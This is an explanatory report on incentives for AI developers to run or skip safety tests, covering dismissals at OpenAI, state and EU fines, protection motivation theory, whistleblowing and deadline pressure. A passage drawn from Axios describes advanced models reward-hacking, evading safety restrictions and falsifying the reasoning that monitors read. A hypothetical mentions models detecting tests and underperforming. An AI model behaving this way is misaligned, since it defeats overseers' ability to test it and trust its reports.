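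Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed a voluntary White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. Their argument also assumes that OpenAI had agreed to let evaluators see whatever the three dismissed employees shared, which nobody outside the company has been able to check.

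### The effect on the staff who stayed

Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, its remaining employees have to guess which actions will get them fired. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but the fear would be reasonable. When an employer punishes people without explaining exactly what they did, cautious staff avoid anything similar. An OpenAI engineer who doesn't know which message to an outsider got Korbak fired may decide not to message outsiders at all.

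If staff stop telling outside assessors about rushed tests, safety rules elsewhere in the company could weaken. Teams would be less likely to get caught, and the chance of getting caught seems to deter people more than the size of the penalty does.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, why it was a fireable offence, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, along with a promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

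On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, which partly met the letter's first request. Altman had promised in September that assessors would have access similar to an employee's, but the actual terms are narrower. One assessor, Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, can discuss confidential matters only with OpenAI-approved employees. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

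Staff now have clearer guidance than Korbak says he had, but an employee still can't report a rushed test to Apollo on her own initiative without OpenAI finding out. In early December, the two organisations publicly disagreed about access. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised, and OpenAI's Mark Chen said Meinke had misrepresented the offer while talks were still under way. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

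### Earlier dismissals and exit terms

Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired two researchers over alleged leaks. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on keeping advanced AI safe, and Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The reporters could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to his account in thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, he had earlier sent the board a memo after a major security incident, warning that spies could steal the company's models, and the personnel department gave him an official warning for it. He said OpenAI told him that this memo was the reason he was being dismissed and not just warned again. If so, he was punished more harshly for sharing the document because he had taken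 a security concern to the board. Critics suspect the same pattern in the 2026 case, but in Aschenbrenner's case too, the public version of the conversation comes from the dismissed employee.

The same year, OpenAI's exit terms showed that a company can penalise speech without firing anyone. Departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported. After journalists revealed the terms in May, Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never actually taken back anyone's earned shares. The company then released former employees from the promise. In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an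 open letter that confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

For an employee whose wealth is mostly in company shares, that threat could be worse than losing a salary. It also applied when she otherwise had the least to fear from speaking, because she was leaving anyway. It could deter staff even if OpenAI never carried it out, as long as they believed the company might.

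Some dismissals involve other alleged misconduct. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the planned release of AI-generated erotica in ChatGPT. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. These accounts don't establish why OpenAI fired her or whether the accusation is true.

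Dismissal can also do very little harm to a sought-after researcher. In January 2026 Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, fired its co-founder Barret Zoph for what its chief executive, Mira Murati, reportedly called "unethical conduct". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced it was hiring him and said the move had been in the works for several weeks. Sources close to Thinking Machines alleged that Zoph had given confidential information to competitors. According to Gizmodo, an OpenAI executive told her staff that the company did not share Murati's concerns, and that Zoph had told Murati two days before she fired him that he was thinking of leaving. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but Zoph had a new job straight away. The engineer in the earlier example stood to lose $400,000 if her employer dismissed her, but that threat would deter her far less if a competitor would hire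 her the same week.

### Why skipped tests are missing from the public cases

None of these dismissals, on either side's account, was a punishment for skipping or rushing a safety test. The closest public case, at xAI in 2025, involved a product change that bypassed review. That February, users found that xAI had instructed its Grok chatbot to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI admitted that someone had got around its review process and changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation, which violated its internal policies. It promised additional checks and round-the-clock monitoring, but its statement did not name the employee or announce any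 punishment.

Outsiders would probably not hear about most punishments for skipped tests, even if companies imposed them often. An engineer who loses her bonus has little reason to publicise it. Her employer has a legal reason to keep quiet if the test was part of its published framework, because announcing the punishment would amount to admitting a breach for which California can fine the company. The absence of public cases is therefore weak evidence that companies leave such breaches unpunished.

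Still, there are reasons to expect companies to punish leaks more readily than skipped tests. When a leak reaches the press, the company learns that somebody broke a rule and can search messages to find out who. The leak also harms the company by helping competitors or embarrassing its executives. A skipped test may leave no trace except a gap in a file. Skipping it gets the product out sooner, and most of any resulting harm may fall on people outside the company. The employee who skipped it may also have been following a manager's orders, and that manager would then have to start an investigation into their own conduct.

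OpenAI's statements are consistent with this difference. A company that forgives good-faith mistakes will probably forgive a team that runs too few test questions because time is short, as long as the team is open about it. That is sensible if it encourages people to admit errors. But staff may conclude that the company treats testing lapses as mistakes and disclosures as breaches of trust, and under deadline pressure they will take more care to avoid disclosures than testing lapses.

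### Fines on the company

Governments have begun to penalise companies that break safety promises, whether or not those companies discipline their staff. The clearest example is California's Senate Bill 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own safety framework. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide to the law for laboratory staff, notes that the amount depends on the severity of the violation. The fine applies only to developers that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The state can also fine them for misleading statements about catastrophic risk or for failing to report a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days, so a company that breaks its framework and conceals the result could face several penalties.

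New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but requires more detailed frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the European Union's AI Act, it is not a separate offence for a company to break its own framework, so the European Commission would have to show that the company had failed in its duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. The EU's Code of Practice describes how companies can meet those duties. Enforcement of the duties was due to begin in August 2026. The maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

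These maximums are easier to judge as stretches of a company's revenue. The two companies below are invented.

| Law | Maximum fine | For a company earning $1 billion a year | For a company earning $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 9 hours of revenue | 26 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | 9 hours, then 26 hours | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes |
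| European Union, AI Act | 3% of revenue or €15 million | 11 days | 11 days |

Suppose the larger company could launch a model a week early by skipping a test that its framework requires. It takes in about $385 million in an ordinary week. If the new model raised that week's revenue by 1%, the company would gain about $3.8 million, so it would come out ahead even if it were certain to pay California's maximum fine for one violation. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. If the company put the chance of paying that at 5%, the expected cost would be $30 million, and the early launch would have to raise the week's revenue by about 8% to cover it.

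The real break-even points are higher because only part of revenue is profit, though customers who arrive a week early may stay for years, which would lower them. The total penalty also depends on how California counts violations, which remains unclear. If each missing evaluation were a separate violation, skipping twenty could cost $20 million.

Under SB 53, the company pays the fine, not the executive who decided to launch. If she owns 1% of the company, a $1 million fine costs her about $10,000, while a launch that earns an extra $10 million is worth about $100,000 to her. Because her stake reduces the fine and the gain by the same proportion, a fine too small to deter the company is also too small to deter her as a shareholder. If she also receives a bonus for launching on time, she keeps all of it and bears almost none of the fine.

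A fine on the company affects the person who approved the launch only if the company cuts her pay or dismisses her. The company could just as easily blame the engineer named on the incomplete test file. To deter such approvals, the board would have to penalise whoever gave them, which California's penalty clause doesn't require.

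## Whether developers believe that the rules work and that speaking up helps

In the expected-cost model, an engineer runs a safety test only because her employer might punish her for skipping it. But she may also want to prevent the harm the test guards against. How strongly this motivates her depends on whether she thinks the test works and that she can run it properly, and whether she expects anyone to act on what she finds. Researchers have measured the first two beliefs among office workers. There is less evidence on AI developers, and it consists mainly of two surveys of practitioners across the wider industry and press reports from inside the frontier laboratories.

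### Protection motivation theory

The American psychologist Ronald Rogers published protection motivation theory in 1975 to explain why frightening warnings, such as those about smoking, persuade some people but not others. In his first version, people consider how bad a threat is, how likely it is, and whether the recommended response works. Rogers multiplied the three together, so a person who was sure the response was useless would have no motivation to adopt it, however bad the threat.

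Rogers revised protection motivation theory in 1983. He added self-efficacy, a concept from the psychologist Albert Bandura, along with the drawbacks of the response (response cost) and the rewards of carrying on as before. He also stopped multiplying the beliefs together and grouped them into two judgements. In the threat appraisal, people weigh the severity and likelihood of the harm against what they gain by ignoring it. In the coping appraisal, they weigh whether the recommended step reduces the danger (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy) against the step's drawbacks. For example, an engineer close to a launch date might earn a bonus by ignoring the threat, while running a safety test might take her a week.

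The revised theory predicts that a more frightening threat won't make people more careful if they doubt that the remedy works or that they can use it. It may even make them less careful, because denying the danger is the easiest way left to feel better about it.

Psychologists have mostly applied the theory to dangers that people face themselves, such as the damage smoking does to their lungs. An engineer who tests whether a model will help someone make biological weapons is mostly protecting strangers, so her belief that the test works won't influence her much unless she cares about them.

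### Three beliefs that can come apart

A developer who doubts a rule will object only if she believes that reporting a concern will change what the company does. This belief, called voice efficacy, isn't part of Rogers's theory. A developer can hold any one of the three beliefs without the others. Suppose a company requires a test of whether its new model can help make biological weapons, and three engineers are responsible for the test.

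Ana has response efficacy only. She is sure that the test would catch a dangerous model, but she has never run such a test, and her manager did nothing when she last asked for help. Ben has self-efficacy only. He could run the test in an afternoon, but he thinks a capable model would detect it and deliberately underperform, and he expects nobody to listen if he says so. Chloe has voice efficacy. She shares Ben's doubts about the test and, like Ana, doesn't know how to run it, but the company postponed a launch after her last complaint, so she asks the head of safety for a better test.

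All three may not run the test. Training would help Ana but not Ben, who needs either a test he can believe in or a manager who will listen to his criticism. The threat of dismissal might get Ben to run the test, but he would have little reason to run it thoroughly.

### What belief in the test adds to the engineer's choice

The engineer in the earlier example stood to gain $30,000 by skipping a test and faced an expected punishment of $20,000, so she skipped it. Suppose she also thinks there is a 20% chance that the untested model would cause serious harm, and that she would give up $200,000 to prevent that harm if it were certain. Averting it is then worth $40,000 to her. (These figures are invented too.) She runs the test if

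p × C + s × r × H > B

where p × C is the expected punishment and B is the benefit of skipping, as before. H is the $40,000, r is the chance she gives a properly run test of averting the harm, and s is the chance she gives herself of running it properly.

| Her belief that the test works (r) | Her belief that she can run it (s) | Value of running it | Total with expected punishment | Does she run it? |
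|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | $20,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| 10% | 100% | $4,000 | $24,000 | No |
| 50% | 40% | $8,000 | $28,000 | No |
| 50% | 60% | $12,000 | $32,000 | Yes |

If the developer is fully confident in herself, she runs the test if she thinks it has more than a 25% chance of averting the harm. Raising her estimate of that chance from 10% to 50% makes running the test worth $16,000 more to her. The company would have to raise the chance of dismissal from 5% to 9% to get the same effect.

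Under the formula, better tests also won't change her decision if she places too little value on averting the harm. If that value were only $8,000, even a perfect test would bring the total to just $28,000, and she would still skip it.

### Evidence from computer-security rules

In Herath and Rao's survey of 312 employees, severe penalties weakened the intention to follow security rules, while employees who thought their own precautions made a difference to the company's security intended more strongly to comply. Herath and Rao's second paper on the survey, which used protection motivation theory, linked the belief that precautions work (response efficacy) to a better opinion of the security policy, and employees' confidence that they could comply (self-efficacy) to a stronger intention to follow it. Employees with more resources also felt more able to comply. If the same is true of AI developers,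 a company could raise self-efficacy by reserving enough computing time for the required tests.

A single survey can't establish that efficacy generally outweighs punishment. In 2017, Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, who later produced the meta-analysis of 95 papers, analyzed 25 studies. They found that employees' attitudes, norms and beliefs were important for compliance, while rewards and punishment had a relatively weak link to it. This supports the idea that people comply because they think the rules work, but only indirectly, since attitudes and norms include much besides efficacy, such as a sense that breaking rules is wrong.

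As with the research on sanctions, causation may also run the other way. An employee who has spent years locking her computer may decide that it is useful because she doesn't want to think she has wasted her time.

AI safety tests are also harder to trust than most security precautions. Anyone can see how a locked screen keeps a passer-by out of a file, but experts disagree about whether a test can reveal everything a model can do. AI developers therefore probably differ more in their opinions of required tests than office workers do in their opinions of security precautions, so those opinions would have a greater effect on behaviour.

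### Developers outside the frontier laboratories

Most developers who work with AI build products on models someone else has trained. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 such developers for about an hour each, surveyed 86 more, and compared their concerns with 874 incidents from a public database of AI failures. The developers were generally well aware of safety problems such as leaked data and misuse, but their precautions varied widely in thoroughness and were often inadequate, especially when they were preparing a project and choosing a model.

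Gao and colleagues trace much of this to a lack of concrete guidelines and policies, and say that poor documentation and gaps in knowledge make it worse. These developers see the threat but don't know what to do about it, and heavier penalties wouldn't help them learn which checks to run. Their position resembles what protection motivation theory calls low self-efficacy.

In the survey, developers rated how important various concerns were, how often they took certain actions, and how strongly they agreed that certain difficulties existed. The survey didn't measure whether they believed the actions reduced the danger. The answers therefore don't distinguish developers who skipped a check because they didn't know about it from those who skipped it because they thought it pointless.

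Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, including managers, developers, testers and security staff, in August and September 2024. They asked how familiar respondents were with AI ethics principles and government initiatives, and what they did to reduce risks. Familiarity varied more among people in the same role than between roles. It was most strongly associated with knowing about AI regulation, particularly the EU's AI Act.

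What people did about risk depended more on their jobs. Product managers often set guidelines and arranged training, while developers checked a model's outputs and its performance for different groups of people. Researchers complained that they lacked precise guidance for writing ethics statements. This division of labour can work well, but it can also let everyone assume that a check is somebody else's job. A developer who thinks her manager is responsible for a test won't consider whether she could run it herself. Baldwin and colleagues describe earlier research by Pant and colleagues in which unclear roles led practitioners to shift responsibility to users or senior management.

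Developers may also know a principle but doubt that a particular test works, or believe it works but not run it before a launch. The people in both surveys mostly work for ordinary software companies, and neither survey measured what they did when a deadline was close. The surveys are better evidence of why developers may not know what to do than of why those who do know might skip a step.

### Doubts inside Anthropic and OpenAI

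At the frontier laboratories, lack of knowledge is less likely to be the main problem, since some of the staff design the tests themselves, but many reportedly doubt that their safeguards are good enough. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

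The sources gave technical reasons for their doubts. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety restrictions. The most advanced internal models have also sometimes hidden or falsified the written reasoning that safety staff check, the sources said. One researcher told Axios that once models are smarter than people and able to trick them, many existing methods "go out the window".

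Doubt about response efficacy is doubt that the safeguards themselves work. An engineer with this doubt might give a test a 10% chance of averting harm because she understands the test well. Reassuring her that it works wouldn't help, and would be dishonest if she is right.

Mills' sources also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An engineer who shares that fear may skip even an accurate test, because a test prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result. Suppose she thinks a test is 80% likely to reveal a danger. If she expects executives to delay the launch 60% of the time when it does, the test has a 48% chance of averting the harm. That chance adds $19,200 to the $20,000 expected punishment, and she runs the test. If she expects them to delay only 10% of the time, the chance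 falls to 8% and adds $3,200, so she skips the test.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to improve security. Seeing a delay should give staff more confidence than a promise would, because it shows them what executives do when safety and the schedule conflict.

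The Axios account is limited evidence of whether developers follow safety rules. It describes what people believed about future releases, and doesn't establish that any of them skipped a test or ran one carelessly as a result. Its sources were people familiar with the debates, and two dozen of them could be most of a safety team or a tiny fraction of the staff at two large companies.

### Whether staff expect a warning to change anything

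An employee may keep quiet because she is afraid or because she thinks speaking up is futile. Suppose that objecting to a weak test carries a 1% chance of losing her $400,000 job, so the expected cost is $4,000. If the company's response would avert a $40,000 harm, she speaks up only when she thinks the chance of a response is above 10%. If she puts the chance at 5%, her objection is worth $2,000 and she stays silent. The company could change her mind by showing that it acts on objections, or by protecting her well enough to cut the risk to her job to 0.25%, which would lower the expected cost to $1,000.

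Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* describes the views of David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency and left after more than three years. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company fixes safety problems only after they appear. He said he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in its thinking, but that this was next to impossible because everything was moving so fast. Employees lower down in a company can also come to see speaking up as futile when nobody answers their emails. Staff who sent warnings before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face reportedly got no answer.

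Fear is more prominent in a survey by Movchan Agency, which Mousicos (2026) covered in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*. It found that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. As reasons, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing shares. OpenAI's October dismissals probably made such fears worse.

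The 82% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the question covered worries about a product's capability or accuracy as well as its safety. A worker who once let an exaggerated accuracy claim pass would be counted in it, even if she had raised every safety problem she saw. The survey also covered AI workers in general, so it is poor evidence about the few companies that build frontier models.

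Speaking up sometimes works, although the best-known successes came through legislators and regulators outside the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that campaigns for better protection for AI employees. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* documents six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from frontier AI and other large technology companies. One insider's testimony helped shape the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. Another's reports to American regulators contributed to the recall of two million vehicles. These people had reason to think that legislators and regulators would listen, but their success is weak evidence of whether a manager will postpone an imminent launch when an engineer raises a concern.

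Research on whistleblowers in other industries mainly supports reducing the risks of speaking up and compensating people who take them. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They conclude that government whistleblower programmes will be more effective if they pay whistleblowers, protect them and let them report anonymously. However, the study only covers cases in which someone spoke up, so it can't show how many colleagues knew the same facts and said nothing.

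### Who agrees to answer

AIWI worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies assess concerns, and which channels staff use. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results are public yet.

The survey should come closer than anything else so far to measuring whether staff at these companies believe that speaking up helps. But it is anonymous, respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, and AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies. This will make it hard to tell whether staff have more faith in speaking up at companies whose frameworks promise protection from retaliation. To check that respondents work at the laboratories, AIWI relies on how it recruits them and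 on small questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

Employers can make such research difficult. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over an earlier campaign that asked employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

People with strong opinions are usually more willing to answer surveys, which can distort the results badly. Suppose 200 of a laboratory's 1,000 employees doubt its safeguards, and 40% of them reply to a survey, but only 10% of the other 800 do. Each group sends 80 replies, so half the respondents have doubts, although only a fifth of the staff do.

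People who agree to take part in studies of AI developers and researchers may not be representative. Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the group isn't representative, since it approached people through its own contacts, safety staff were overrepresented, and those who agreed mostly had something to say. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face for interviews, and only 17 booked one. The AI Impacts survey of researchers was much larger, with 1,489 answers to its question about human extinction, but only about a tenth of the people approached responded.

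Departures bias the evidence in the opposite direction. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. If others think as he does, people who lose faith in the safeguards tend to resign, so a survey of the remaining staff shows more confidence than one taken before they left. Robinson, for example, no longer qualifies for AIWI's survey.

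The people whose answers would be most useful may be the hardest to reach. A product engineer who skipped a safety test because she thought it pointless has strong reasons not to tell a journalist, while a safety researcher who thinks the tests are too weak has a reason to talk.

### Skipping the rules or asking for stricter ones

Protection motivation theory predicts that developers who think a safety step is useless will be less likely to take it. The developers who have spoken publicly or to reporters have mostly asked for more safeguards instead. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) drew on interviews with a dozen employees of four AI companies about what followed. Six of them said some staff were urging top executives to pause development until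 proper safeguards existed. Other employees had formed groups such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an informal project to create "stronger safeguards". Concern had been building for months, and Fortune (2026) links it to a July letter from more than 1,300 employees across the frontier laboratories.

This is consistent with the theory, which covers whether people adopt a recommended step but not whether they ask for a better one. Chloe, in the earlier example, asked for a better step because she expected the company to listen. Ben had the same doubts but didn't expect it to listen, so he would be more likely to skip the test, run it half-heartedly or resign. On this reasoning, voice efficacy partly determines how people act on their doubts.

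People also doubt tests for opposite reasons. Some think the model is so dangerous that the test won't catch everything, and they want a stricter test or no launch. The staff in the Axios and Irish Times accounts belong to this group. Others think the model is so obviously harmless that testing it is a formality, and they want to get on with the launch. They are more likely to skip a step when time is short, but because they see no danger to warn about, few press reports describe them.

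The two reactions can also occur in the same person. In the Movchan survey, 72% of respondents said they would support a pause on AI capability, and 82% had kept quiet about a concern. If everyone answered both questions, more than half must have supported a pause and also kept quiet. An engineer might sign a letter calling for better tests and then rush through the existing ones because she thinks they prove nothing. A laboratory could look for this by comparing its test logs with anonymous staff answers about whether the tests work, but none appears to have published such a comparison.

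## What a deadline does to rule-following

Developers who believe in a safety test can still run it badly, or not at all, when they run out of time. In the earlier example, the engineer earned $30,000 by skipping a test, so the deadline and the money both gave her a reason to skip it. Even without the bonus, she may have to fit six weeks of required work into the three weeks before launch. Psychologists have studied people under this kind of time pressure, mostly in short experiments, and other researchers have studied auditors, office workers and programmers. There is less evidence from AI companies, and it comes mainly from former OpenAI employees.

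### How people work when time runs short

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson asked people to choose between gambles and recorded which information they looked at. Under a time limit, people sped up. When the limit was tight, they also ignored some information and switched to simpler ways of choosing. This was often sensible. In the researchers' computer simulations, several shortcuts gave better results than a thorough method that ran out of time partway through.

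A testing team with one week left might reason the same way. Five well-chosen tests may reveal more than the first half of a list of twenty. But if the rule requires all twenty, a team that runs only those five has broken it, even if that was the best use of the week.

Under a deadline, people probably skip the work that others won't notice is missing. A launch needs a working product, a price and a demonstration, and colleagues will ask about any that are missing. A safety test usually produces only a report that the model didn't do anything dangerous, so the product looks the same on launch day if an engineer skips the test.

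A tester who is short of time can also run a test with too few attempts, which is harder to spot than skipping it. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 10% of its attempts. Ten attempts would give her a 65% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, but a single attempt would give her only a 10% chance, and the file would still show that she ran the test.

An engineer who needs more time to follow a safety rule could ask for it, but many people are reluctant to. *Extension request avoidance predicts greater time stress among women* (Whillans et al., 2021), which reports nine studies, found that women were less likely than men to ask for an extension, even when the deadline was explicitly adjustable and more time would have improved their work. Launch dates are harder to move than most of those deadlines because another week for one engineer also delays the sales staff, the executives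 and every team that has finished on time.

Robert Austin modelled this problem in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). His programmers care about quality but fear that missing a deadline would hurt their careers, so they take shortcuts that managers can't see. Allowing extra time doesn't always prevent this, because when most people finish on time, the few who don't look incompetent. Under very tight deadlines, almost everyone is late sometimes, so being late carries less stigma and programmers have less reason to take hidden shortcuts. This result comes from a mathematical model, not from observing real programmers. It assumes that the company tolerates late work, so it wouldn't apply to a launch date that executives refuse to move.

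### Why safety tests lose time first

Many safety tests come late in a project because they need a nearly finished model. Any delay in building the model therefore leaves less time for the tests, unless the company also postpones the launch.

Suppose a company plans to launch a model in 20 weeks, with ten for training, four for turning the model into a product and six for safety testing. A hardware fault delays training by a week, the product work takes a week longer than planned, and a late change to the model adds another week. The earlier stages have overrun by three weeks, or about 21%, but because the launch date hasn't moved, safety testing has lost half its time.

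| Work in the test slot | Planned time | Time after the delays |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the tests on the final model | 1 week | 1 week |
| Running the tests | 2 weeks | 4 days |
| Outside experts try to misuse the model | 1 week | 1 day |
| Fixing faults and testing again | 1 week | None |
| Writing the reports and getting them reviewed | 1 week | 1 week |
| Total | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |

The team can't shorten the set-up, because the tests won't run without it, or the reports, because the review committee needs them. That leaves one working week for tests and repairs that should have taken four. The file contains a finished report whether testing was cut short or not. If an expert finds a serious fault on the last day of testing, the company has to postpone the launch, release the model with the fault, or release it with a quick, untested repair.

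In this example, the hardware engineers, the product team and the executive who kept the launch date each made a choice that looked reasonable. Nobody decided to neglect safety, but the testers had to absorb all three delays.

People also often underestimate how long their work will take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked psychology students when they would finish their final-year theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, or 64% longer. In the invented schedule, an overrun of 43% in the earlier stages would use up all the time set aside for testing. Professional planners should do better than students writing their first thesis, but they would have to do much better to leave enough time for the tests.

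A company can reduce the time pressure by testing earlier versions of the model while training continues, as OpenAI's framework provides. This gives the team early warning of dangerous abilities. But the results may not hold for the finished model, and a late change can make them out of date when there is no time to repeat the tests.

In calv.info's *Reflections on OpenAI*, a former OpenAI engineer says the company "changes direction on a dime" and commits fully once it has decided. He admired this because people could act on new information instead of sticking to an old plan. For a testing team, however, each change can mean a new version to test before the same launch date. He doesn't say that OpenAI's safety tests suffered as a result.

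### Seminary students who were late for a talk

*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), by John Darley and Daniel Batson, reports the best-known experiment on hurry and moral behaviour. The researchers sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to another building to give a short talk. They told some students that they were late, some that the assistant was ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. The man was working for the researchers, who recorded whether each student offered help.

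| How hurried the student was | Students | Offered help |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Expected now | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| Already late | 10 | 1 (10%) |

These students were training for a profession that values helping strangers, and the researchers had offered them no bonus for arriving early. Unlike most studies of security rules, the experiment measured what people did rather than what they said they would do. But its groups were so small that if one more late student had stopped, the rate in that group would have doubled.

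Half the students in Darley and Batson's experiment were on their way to give a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a wounded man. Of these, 53% offered help, compared with 29% of those whose talk was about careers. Darley and Batson concluded that the topic of the talk had no reliable effect on helping. Anthony Greenwald reanalysed the data in 1975 and argued that the data didn't justify that conclusion. The experiment was too small to show whether reminding people of a moral rule helps them follow it when they are in a hurry.

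In *Failure to Help When in a Hurry* (1978), Batson and five colleagues ran a related experiment with 40 male undergraduates, but also varied how much the student's arrival mattered to the researcher. Hurry greatly reduced helping among students who thought the researcher needed them, but made little difference among those who thought he didn't. The late students may therefore have been torn between two people who needed them, rather than indifferent to the man in the doorway. Nobody appears to have repeated the original experiment on a large scale, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

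Like the students, an engineer close to launch has people waiting for her. She will probably never meet the people a dangerous model might harm, whereas the students could see and hear the man in the doorway. However, she has weeks to decide, while the students had seconds, and she has a written company rule to follow.

### Auditors, office workers and programmers

Auditors are a closer comparison. They check a company's accounts by following a list of steps, with a fixed number of hours for each and a reporting date at the end. Outsiders rely on auditors' conclusions but rarely see their working papers. In a 2003 survey of Australian auditors by Coram, Ng and Woodliff, 63% admitted to at least sometimes cutting the quality of their work. Such cuts include marking a step as complete without doing it, which researchers call premature sign-off, and thin work such as skimming a document or accepting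 a client's weak explanation.

Auditors have good reason to hide the shortcuts they take, so the true figure may be higher than the surveys show. The surveys also rely on memory and can't prove that time limits caused the shortcuts. Auditors who exceed their hours may get worse performance reviews, so the surveys don't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of rewards for speed.

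Linda McDaniel's *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance* (1990) is better evidence of cause, because she gave auditors the same audit task under different time limits and measured their performance directly. As the pressure rose, the auditors worked more efficiently but did the work less well. The task was an exercise, though, with no real client.

Research on computer security has similar findings. Chowdhury, Adam and Skinner (2019) reviewed it in *The impact of time pressure on cybersecurity behaviour* and found that time pressure was generally associated with less secure behaviour, but that few researchers had studied the link directly. This research relies more on self-reports, often from interviews and questionnaires about intentions or past conduct, which people usually answer without a deadline.

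In *Email fraud*, Jones and colleagues (2019) asked 224 people to judge whether emails were genuine, and those told to answer faster made more mistakes. The task tested skill rather than rule-following, since a person in a hurry might judge emails badly and still follow every rule she remembers.

Software development is much more like safety testing. *Time pressure in software engineering* (Kuutila et al., 2020) reviewed 102 papers. Most of the high-quality studies reported that developers under time pressure produced more work, but of lower quality. The pressure usually came from poor estimates of how much work a project needed, which is also why the testers in the hypothetical schedule lost their three weeks.

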